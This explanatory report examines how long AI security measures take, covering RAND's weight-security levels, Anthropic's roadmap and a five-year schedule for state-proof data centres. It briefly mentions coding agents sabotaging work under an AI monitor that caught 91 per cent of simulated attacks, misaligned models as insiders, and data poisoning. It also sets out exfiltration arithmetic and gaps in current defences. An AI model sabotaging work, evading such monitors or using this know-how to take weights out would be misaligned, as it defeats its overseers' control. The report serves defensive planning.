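# Lead times required to put AI safety and security measures in place

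## What a lead time measures, and when the clock starts and stops

A lead time is the time between starting a process and getting its result. The term comes from manufacturing, where it means the time between an order and its delivery. For example, a car buyer may wait two weeks for one model and six months for another. In AI safety and security, the lead time for a measure runs from the decision to adopt it to the day it works as intended.

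AI safety and security measures can take anywhere from months to many years to put in place. A company may rebuild its data centres so that foreign spies cannot copy its AI models. A parliament may pass a law on how companies test those models, and the government then has to staff an office that can enforce it. Engineers have to agree on technical standards, and researchers have to find methods of making AI systems behave as intended and then check that those methods work. AI models keep improving while this work goes on, and a measure that arrives after the danger it addresses is mostly too late to be useful.

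Much of the work falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because fixed thresholds go out of date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

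Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it, which is why so much security work concerns them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to tell that it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks with over 100 contributing experts, defines alignment by behaviour alone, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The ability to tell matters just as much for planning, because a system might have the right propensity for years before anyone could show it, and nobody could safely rely on it until then.

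The last term is the capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a given measure needs to be in place already. For example, before a model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, its developer needs a way to keep thieves from taking it. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 that pair thresholds with measures, typically as if-then commitments to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain ability. The law now requires large frontier developers in California to define such thresholds. If-then commitments work well for quick measures, such as a filter that a company can switch on the day a test shows that a model has reached the threshold. Work on slow measures, such as a new building, has to begin earlier, when the company can only forecast that a model will reach the threshold.

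### From first idea to working measure

The road has four stages: deciding, designing, building or enacting, and becoming effective.

Deciding means that someone notices a problem, proposes a measure and persuades whoever has the authority to adopt it. Waiting for evidence can take up much of this time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The lead time itself starts only once the decision is made, but a plan for a measure that nobody has adopted yet also needs to allow for the time spent deciding.

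Designing turns the decision into something that a contractor can build or a legislature can vote on, such as a floor plan or the text of a bill. The next stage is building or enacting it, which includes the obviously slow items. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, focuses on requirements that need years of notice: constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up an organisation's abilities. Chips are an awkward case because the AI developer does not design most of them. Security features in a chip take years to develop, and a developer that wants a say has to approach the chip maker while the architecture is still open, because it cannot buy that influence later.

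The final stage, becoming effective, is easy to leave out of a plan. A law can be in force while the office that enforces it has no inspectors, and a vault can be finished while staff still prop its door open. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) estimates that a book takes about five years from first planning to real impact, including at least one year after publication.

Economists similarly divide the delay in fiscal and monetary policy into two parts. The "inside lag" is the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock and respond, and the "outside lag" is the time the response then takes to affect the economy. The outside lag is long and can also vary. A policy that took 20 months to work last time may take 10 or 30 the next, so one past case is a weak guide.

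### One inspectorate, nine durations

In a hypothetical country, a parliamentary committee proposes an inspectorate in month 0 to check how well frontier developers guard their model weights. The government formally adopts the plan in month 12 and first spends money on it in month 18, to hire a small team. Parliament passes the act in month 24, and companies must comply from month 36. The first good evidence that the inspectorate works comes in month 54, when the inspectors finish their first round of visits, having caught most of the weaknesses that a test team had planted.

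| Counting from | to the act on paper | to the act in force | to inspections shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 24 months | 36 months | 54 months |
| Formal decision | 12 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| First spending | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |

All nine figures are correct, so a minister who wants to look quick can quote six months and a critic can quote four and a half years. Quoting the same number for different spans is more dangerous than quoting different numbers, because people appear to agree. The table gives three years both for the time from the first proposal to the act in force and for the time from the first spending to working inspections. Two officials could both plan on three years and differ by 18 months about when that period ends. The lead time as defined at the start, from decision to working measure, is 42 months.

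The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contracts* (2018) reported that the Army's contracting command timed its contract awards from the day its officials received an adequate package of requirements, while the Air Force started counting later, when it asked companies for offers. The Department of Defense wanted to award weapons contracts faster but had no common baseline. The auditors then measured the time from request for offers to award for 129 contracts. The times ranged from less than a month to over four years, and the contract's value did not explain the difference. The sample does not represent all defence contracts, but with a range this wide, an average would be a poor basis for planning.

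The department has since adopted a single definition with the same start and end points, and the figures have become useful. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) shows that median award times generally fell between the 2019 and 2022 fiscal years, while the median for contracts above $50 million grew by 70 days. These times cover only part of the wait, because the clock starts after the department has decided what to buy and stops when the contract is signed, before the contractor has delivered anything under it.

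Every duration from here on has a stated start and end. Where the records allow, it runs from the formal decision to evidence that the measure works. Often the records contain only other dates, such as the introduction of a bill or the publication of a standard. Those durations are labeled with the events they run between, and a planner has to add an estimate for the missing stages.

### What money can and cannot speed up

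Extra money or staff can shorten a stage when people can do its parts at the same time. Ten teams can inspect ten data centres in about the time one team needs to inspect one. Extra resources help much less when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives an example of the sequential kind, in which engineers try to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they could not do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Better tools, such as a simulator good enough to test many changes to the production line at once, can lower this minimum time, but someone has to develop them first.

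Trammell applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. Faster chips shorten that wait, but adding more chips does not remove it. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find ways to combine their results. He says people have barely studied how strict these limits are. Still, the limits mean that a very large supply of AI labour would not automatically bring every research lead time close to zero.

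Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, supposes that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, and the work within each strand must be done in sequence. The whole job takes 25 years with 184 researchers and still takes 25 years with 10,000, because the longest chain of dependent steps, known as the critical path, sets the minimum. Soares concludes that if such an AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the same work completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

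His numbers are illustrative, and readers of the note disputed how widely his account applies. One objected that the examples of sequential work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could probably work in parallel once it became one. If so, adding staff does little to speed up a field while people are still looking for the right concepts, but helps a lot once the task is clear.

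Construction is somewhere between these cases. A developer can pay for a second shift, or for work on a second site at the same time, but builders still have to lay the foundations before they put up the walls.

When a measure needs the consent of a legislature or a standards committee, enough members have to be persuaded, and hiring more staff does not produce their votes. Making a decision a priority can help where money does not, though the office responsible may still have to wait for others. Defence contracting officials told GAO that award times depended partly on whether an office had made the contract a priority, and partly on how quickly the bidders answered requests for more information.

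### Counting back from a known date

Suppose that everyone knew when a capability threshold would arrive. The planning question would then be a subtraction:

latest start = date by which the measure must work − lead time

A measure that takes three years and must work by January 2030 has to start by January 2027, which is a month away as of December 2026. A four-year measure with the same deadline needed to start by January 2026.

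The deadline for acting depends on when the clock starts. The government with the inspectorate took a year to get from proposal to decision, then six months to get from decision to first spending. If the three years run from the first spending and another government is as slow, its decision was due in July 2026 and its proposal in July 2025. Someone who read "three years" as the whole wait would start a year and a half late.

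Security planners already count backwards from a target date. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to have the option of protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and in March 2026 they concluded that the slow preparations had to start immediately. They also want a developer to be able to activate that protection within six months of deciding to. The six months start at that decision rather than when preparations begin, and are realistic only if the buildings, hardware and trained staff are already in place.

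Forecasts of when real thresholds will arrive differ by decades, and the thresholds themselves have no sharp boundaries. Forethought's essay compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing into it see the haze thicken gradually and cannot point to the step at which they entered. The idea of a cloud was still useful when they were planning the route, because they knew to bring ropes. A planner can likewise prepare for a threshold without knowing the day it will arrive, but has to replace the single date in the subtraction with a range of dates and their probabilities. Waiting for the range to narrow is a poor alternative. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when there will be time only for the crudest responses.

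## Protecting model weights: what can be done within about a year

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, estimates that the quickest worthwhile protections for model weights take about a year to put in place. The study examines how thieves might copy a frontier model and what would stop them.

The research team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and most of the others worked in government security or the security industry. From the interviews and published records, the team listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. The experts then helped score how likely each attack was to succeed for five classes of attacker,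 from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and a system reaches a level if it can probably stop that class. RAND also sorted defences by class of attacker, so a defence against bribery belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly bribe someone. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

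| Level | Attackers it should stop | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, regular software updates, a log of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, hardware keys for login, a security test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, staff screening, expert attack teams, two independent layers of defence |
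| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |

SL5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged it unattainable in 2024.

The steps between levels are uneven. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere so that no forgotten server is left unprotected. It doesn't cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3 the defenders must assume that the attacker is an employee or has an employee's login. At SL4 they stop trusting software with the critical protections and build these into hardware, which may mean changing how they set up data centres. The staffing requirement also grows. For SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent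 of the workforce, whichever is larger, which would be 250 people at a company of 5,000.

### Eight measures to start at once

RAND listed eight measures as urgent for frontier developers and judged most of them feasible within about a year, provided that a company made them a priority:

- write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights
- bring all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems
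- cut the number of people with access to them
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model, so that nobody can copy the weights that way
- run an insider-threat programme, which screens staff and trains them to report suspicious behaviour
- build several layers of defence, in case one fails
- hire outside red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses
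- adopt confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them

The estimate of about a year runs from when the company prioritizes the work to when the measures are in place. It excludes the time needed to persuade management beforehand and to show afterwards that the measures work. RAND considered confidential computing harder than the other seven measures, so the estimate is least reliable for that one.

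The measures also depend on one another. Cutting the list of people authorised to read the weights takes only a decision, but those removed from it still need a way to work with the model without reading the weights.

### Hardening the interfaces

The security team first searches for every existing copy of the weights. Researchers may have put copies on other servers for their own experiments, and a thief needs only one badly protected copy. The team then moves the copies to a few central locations. After that, making another copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

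Next, the company has to decide how each group of users will reach the model. RAND describes three arrangements, which a company can combine. In the first, staff may call only functions that the security team has certified, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Certification is harder than it sounds, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone could copy the model by running it billions of times. In the second, researchers can run any code on a machine that strictly limits how much data leaves it. In the third, they can work without limits on computers cut off from every network, in a room where nobody may carry a device in or out, but this costs more and is hard to provide for many people.

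RAND suggests keeping total outgoing data per year below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests that each approved researcher might get a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. Planners should treat the weights as at most a tenth of their size in memory, because a thief can compress them or make do with part of them. A one-terabyte model then counts as 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take it out, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. The 1 per cent limit would allow the 50 researchers only one gigabyte a year between them, or 20 megabytes each, so the two suggestions are incompatible for a model of this size.

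The main source of delay is the researchers' own software. Many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, need full access to the weights and fit none of the three arrangements. These tools must be rewritten or replaced, and the weights are not fully protected until the last exemption ends.

Well over a year after RAND's report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was still considering whether to pilot full versions of two measures that RAND had expected to take about a year. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, includes a February 2026 list of seven candidates for "ambitious, possibly unconventional" security projects. One was a pilot in which all research and training would go through interfaces instead of touching the raw weights. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk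 roles. In April the company chose two other projects, though it may have been working on narrower versions of the interface and vetting measures elsewhere.

### Protecting the weights while a chip uses them

Companies know how to encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a sealed area of the processor that other software cannot read.

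RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing, which runs a model inside a sealed area of a chip, to protect the model's weights. The sealed area must withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. It must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. It may run only code that auditors have checked and signed, and that code may output the model's answers but never the weights or the key. Before moving the weights over, a developer therefore has to obtain suitable chips, write code for running the model that is simple enough to audit, and get that code through the audit.

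The chips are the main obstacle. In mid-2024, the confidential-computing features of AI chips did not protect against physical attack, and RAND doubted that they were ready for production use. A developer has to wait for the chip maker to solve this. The rule about signed code is also hard to follow in research, where people change their code constantly.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. Even so, the candidates Anthropic passed over in April 2026 also included a study of whether confidential computing was feasible throughout a model's development. Using it only to serve a finished model to customers is a smaller job, since the code changes less often.

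### Where developers stand

In May 2025 no company had publicly stated its security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated, from contact with the companies, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids.

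The most detailed public evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic. The company calls its stronger tier of protection ASL-3, which is defined differently from the similarly named SL3. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, ASL-3 protects weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last group includes any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

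RAND's SL3 requires stopping insiders, so by its own account Anthropic had not reached it in February. However, some of Anthropic's controls are typical of SL3 or even SL4. For instance, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only company-approved software. These controls do not raise the overall level because, as RAND points out, extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

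There is less public evidence about other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 developers' policies, but a policy only shows what a developer intends to do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels. A planner without inside knowledge should probably assume that the leading companies have implemented SL2 and parts of SL3, and that the others have implemented less.

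Anthropic has not committed to reaching SL4 on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's revised safety policy treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, although the revision did not weaken any existing protection. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

### Announced dates and delivery

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes, so readers can compare promises with results.

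| Goal | First target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Broadly complete on 30 September, after a change of date |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete on time |
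| Automated search for ways around misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October, almost three months early |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Still to come |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | Still to come, with a wider scope |

Most of the finished goals are preparatory or concern something other than theft. The goal of broad hardening is the closest to RAND's list of urgent measures. Its July 2027 date was already in the roadmap in May 2026, which left Anthropic almost 14 months to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements it had in mind. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to this goal without changing the date.

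Anthropic's list of requirements for extreme security took about four times as long as planned. In early April the company allowed six weeks for it. In May it postponed the deadline by four and a half months to put the resources into the broad hardening. The two jobs could have run in parallel if they had not needed the same resources. By the end of September the company had also built prototype workspaces to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers down, but it had largely set aside the physical protections the project was meant to include.

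Anthropic first published its safety policy in September 2023 and activated the ASL-3 standard 20 months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The work itself may have taken less time, since the 20 months are counted from the policy's publication rather than from a decision to begin. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began to implement the standard before any of its models required it. If it had waited for a model to cross the threshold, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the protections.

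### Disagreement among the experts

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details at SL3. From SL4 upwards they disagreed fundamentally, as some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

An estimate of the time to reach SL4 is much less meaningful than one for SL2, because experts disagree about what SL4 requires. An expert who thinks the SL3 measures are enough would add no time beyond SL3. One who wants isolated machines and hardware limits would add the time needed to redesign a data centre. One who believes no defence can work against the strongest states could not give a date for stopping them. Averaging these answers would therefore not represent any expert's view.

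Experts disagreed just as sharply about individual measures. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought limits on outgoing data were very useful and nearly painless, and others thought they were useless and harmful to legitimate work. Researchers might object to a limit as low as the 20 megabytes a year in the example above. According to RAND, the most controversial measures at the higher levels were those expected to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Companies will probably also take longest to decide on these.

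Time estimates are more useful for named measures than for levels, because people who disagree about what SL4 requires can still agree on how long it takes to move every copy of the weights to three locations. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before they invest in the next, because the cost rises steeply. A company that needs several levels within a few years should instead start the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel.

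### A level on paper and a level that withstands attack

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, and did not design its lists of measures as a certification scheme. A company that has implemented every SL3 measure therefore still needs someone to test its defenses by trying to break in.

Ordinary security certificates are a poor substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. For example, long training runs regularly save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, and the standards do not adequately cover who can access these checkpoints. Developers therefore lack a consistent and proven basis for assurance. Anthropic has tried to align its security programme with two of the standards reviewed, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

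An attack by a sufficiently capable red team is better evidence of a company's security level. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, full access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login, so that it can test what an insider could do. The company must test each of its two layers of defence as if the other had already failed, and treat the whole system as insecure if either fails. For SL4, the team also needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. SL2 already requires a penetration test by an accredited firm, so passing one does not prove that a company has reached SL3.

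In tests described in Anthropic's risk report, an AI monitor that watches the company's coding agents for sabotage caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. The public version of the report explains the purpose of each of the company's ten main controls against weight theft but gives no test results for them. There are good reasons to withhold such details, since they could help thieves, but outsiders then have to treat the controls as unproven.

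A planner who can question the company should ask who attacked the system in testing, what access they started with, whether they reached the weights, and what has changed since. Testing also adds to the lead time, because the company has to fix what the red team finds and then let the team try again. RAND's one-year timeline ends before any of this work. The company also has to repeat the tests as attackers improve, because RAND scored the attacks by what was feasible in 2024, and Anthropic warns that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

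## Protection against the most capable states: buildings, chips and vetted staff

A frontier developer that decided in December 2026 to protect its weights against the most capable states would probably need about five years. It would have to construct a shielded building, vet the people who work there, and persuade a chip maker to add security features that AI chips still lacked in March 2026. This estimate uses published durations where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

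RAND calls this level of protection SL5. A system reaches it if someone could plausibly claim it would thwart most top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies. On top of the measures from the lower levels, the developer moves all copies of the weights, except those that serve customers, onto a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody may go near the machines without supervision. The developer makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable supplier. The model's answers must all take the same time, because differences in timing can leak information. SL5 has eight independent layers of defence, twice as many as SL4.

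RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 because off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, so the remaining work was mostly engineering. For example, banks keep encryption keys in sealed devices that use a key without revealing it, and RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI models. RAND also expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

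### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier developers. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art. The attackers spend years and up to $1 billion on it, and they can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The cost of an attack from scratch is a poor guide to how safe a system is because, as RAND points out, a state reuses its tools, so one more operation costs it much less.

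The task force mainly has in mind a company that has almost automated its AI research. Such a company's best model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product, and foreign states have reason to sabotage it as well as steal it. The draft therefore covers research ideas, training data and the model's outputs in addition to the weights. It also counts a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, but leaves measures aimed specifically at that danger to a later version.

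The design places weight enclaves inside a larger network, the SL5 Network. Researchers and AI systems run their experiments on the SL5 Network, which has no link to the internet but may connect several sites over encrypted lines. The enclaves hold the weights, and each occupies a single building. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

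### Shielded buildings

Every computer on the SL5 Network, and every desk where someone uses the network, has to be in a room that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705. The directive sets the US rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence.

The developer first has to decide which threats to protect against. Architects need this decision early, because stopping sabotage and the theft of research ideas means following more of the directive than stopping only the theft of weights and encryption keys. They also have to choose a site with space for fences and controlled areas around the building. The builders then construct a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows and no gaps around ducts or cables. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, since eavesdroppers can reconstruct secrets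 from the faint signals that electronics give off. The machines that hold the weights go into shielded cabinets, which cut the power of those signals to a ten-billionth. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if staff lock sensitive material away.

The last step is accreditation, in which an authority certifies that the room meets the rules. *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, says accreditation takes 12 to 18 months for most rooms and that a revision of the directive could double this to 24 to 36 months.

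These figures describe defence contractors who wait for a government agency to approve their rooms. Under the draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer would approve them, which removes that wait. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, so the faster process may provide weaker evidence that the building is secure.

The rules may also change. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the directive might be out of date and was hindering innovation, according to ClearanceJobs' *Defense Innovation Board Makes Security Recommendations* (2024). Thiergart and colleagues also think SL5 may need an updated version, with additions for AI data centres. A developer that builds to today's rules might have to rebuild some of what it has built.

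### Chips with the right features

An AI chip gets its data and instructions from an ordinary computer, called its host. SL5 has to hold even if an attacker controls the host, so it needs a stricter form of confidential computing than today's chips offer. The chip itself must block the host from its memory and encrypt everything it sends to other chips. In March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial AI chips did not claim that their chips were protected against physical attack.

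The developer has to write these features into its purchase contract early, because the chipmaker can't add them after tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Any left out have to wait for a later generation of chips. When the chips arrive, the developer tests a sample, for instance by trying to read a chip's memory from the host.

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure more exact than "years". Three years from requirements to delivery is a reasonable planning assumption, but the actual time depends on how far the next design has got, so a developer should ask its supplier. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, suggests another way to save time. The US government has tamper-resistant technology that it has not always shared, and licensing it to chip makers could spare them some of the development.

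Developers can do part of the work without the chip maker. An attacker who controls the host might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, developers can allow only larger blocks of code that they have checked separately and in combination. This complicates the software and does not stop the host from reading the chip's memory.

### Vetted staff

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The company sets screening criteria for each level. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and investigators check it against private sources they may lawfully use. For jobs at the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and referees. Monitoring continues after hiring, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months at the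 lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. In 2025, Thiergart called US clearances too slow for the AI industry and said that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. Private vetting might be faster, but the draft includes no estimate of how long it would take.

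It's also unclear whether private vetting can be good enough. A company cannot search intelligence files, and a capable state can give its agent a clean record. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government, or a new law. Nevo cites US nuclear power regulation as a precedent for special screening rules. If SL5 requires a new law, the lead time includes the time needed to pass it.

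The number of people to vet matters as much as the time per person. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in a shielded room at all times. Staffing one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time employees, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

Taken literally, the draft also requires the highest clearance for many ordinary researchers. Anyone who uses the SL5 Network has to sit in a shielded room, and anyone without that clearance needs a constant escort. A company with 500 researchers on the network would have to get them all cleared or employ many escorts.

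### Suppliers and unsolved problems

Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, warns of backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems, some of which come from China. Thiergart thinks moving production to trusted countries would take too long, so the draft relies on checking suppliers instead. The developer lists all of them, ranks them by the damage they could do, writes security requirements into their contracts and those of their subcontractors, and inspects critical parts, for example with X-rays.

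Training data is another supply that needs checking, because an attacker can plant text on the internet that makes a model trained on it misbehave later. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated screening, and to have people review whatever the software flags. But it acknowledges that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker, and that the necessary breakthrough may never come.

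It is also unclear whether anyone can secure long-distance lines between sites against a state. The draft already forbids direct network links between enclaves, so large sets of weights have to be moved on encrypted drives. Companies that now train one model across several sites might have to swap drives daily or train in one place.

Serving a model to the public is harder still. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights. AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of trial and error that cryptographers have had with devices that guard keys.

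Nobody can predict how long a discovery will take, so a schedule that includes one has no finish date. A planner can instead choose a fallback for each unsolved problem, such as training at a single site or keeping the most sensitive model for internal use, and schedule the fallback.

### A five-year schedule

Suppose a developer decides in January 2027 to build an SL5 site and starts at once. The durations in the table are assumptions, except for accreditation, which is set at the bottom of the reported range. Spare time is how long a task can overrun without delaying the finish, if everything else goes to plan.

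| Task | Has to wait for | Duration | Runs in months | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | The decision | 6 months | 0–6 | None |
| Choose site and design building | Requirements | 12 months | 6–18 | None |
| Construct building | Building design | 24 months | 18–42 | None |
| Accredit building | Construction | 12 months | 42–54 | None |
| Design, make and deliver chips | Requirements | 36 months | 6–42 | 6 months |
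| Vet and train first custodians | Requirements | 18 months | 6–24 | 24 months |
| Check other suppliers | Requirements | 12 months | 6–18 | 30 months |
| Install equipment | Building, chips, custodians, suppliers | 6 months | 42–48 | 6 months |
| Attack test and repairs | Accreditation, installation | 6 months | 54–60 | None |

If accreditation takes 12 months, the site opens in month 60, January 2032. The longest sequence of steps runs through the building and its accreditation, so the opening moves to January 2033 if accreditation takes 24 months and to January 2034 if it takes 36.

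Delays elsewhere would have less effect on the finish date. If the chips are a year late, the finish slips by six months. Vetting the first custodians could take twice as long without delaying the finish at all. But clearing 500 researchers at ten a month would take 50 months, leaving only four months to spare before the opening.

If the company's own security officer accredited the building in three months, the site would open only six months earlier, because the chips would then be holding up the opening.

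The task force's target is the end of 2029 at the latest, which is month 36 of this schedule. The chips arrive half a year later, so the developer could not meet the target through faster construction alone. It would need a chip maker that had already started on the right features. The task force's call for an immediate start was, if anything, late. On the default path, AI research will probably be automated before any company reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

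*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that SL5 could take five years. This only weakly supports the schedule, because the post's estimate covers research and development, while the schedule's longest chain of tasks is mostly construction.

### Oak Ridge as a check

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee is planning a classified computing centre under the same directive. It will cover about 329,000 square feet and provide 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling, according to ORNL's *Government Computing Facility*. Hill, Shillings and colleagues (2025), in *Architect-Engineering Design Support Opportunities*, expected the concept design to be complete in December 2025 and a design contract to follow in April 2026. ORNL planned to award the construction contract, worth about $200 million, in March 2027, 15 months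 after the concept design was due.

Two other laboratory buildings give an idea of how long construction might take. ORNL's *Translational Research Capability* describes a research building at Oak Ridge that took about three years to build, from January 2021 to early 2024, though the pandemic may have slowed the work. Jefferson Lab in Virginia expects to build an unclassified data centre in about 18 months, Virginia Business reported. Based on these construction times, the Oak Ridge centre would be built 33 to 51 months after its concept design.

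The schedule allows 36 months for the same steps, which is near the fast end. If they took 51 months, the SL5 site would open after six and a quarter years instead of five. A private company would probably build faster than a laboratory that has to buy through public tenders, but it would have less experience with secret facilities.

### Converting an existing data centre

A developer could try to save time by converting one of its existing data centres. Even if conversion halved the 36 months for design and construction, the site would open only six months earlier, because it would have to wait for the chips. That saving is also doubtful. Area Development reports that some existing SCIFs must be stripped back to the bare shell to meet new rules on radio signals. IAPS considers including security from the outset simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Comer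 and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". Their alternative is a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking and very few people on the premises.

Chips are easier to upgrade than walls, because operators replace them every few years anyway. A company that is unsure whether it will need SL5 can put the shielding into its next building and upgrade the chips later. If it leaves the shielding for later, it may have to tear the building apart to add it.

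### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo doubts that companies will pay for all this themselves. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. He proposes a two-to-three-year US government programme, led from the White House, to develop SL5 protections for software, hardware, staff and buildings, along with shared services such as elite attack teams.

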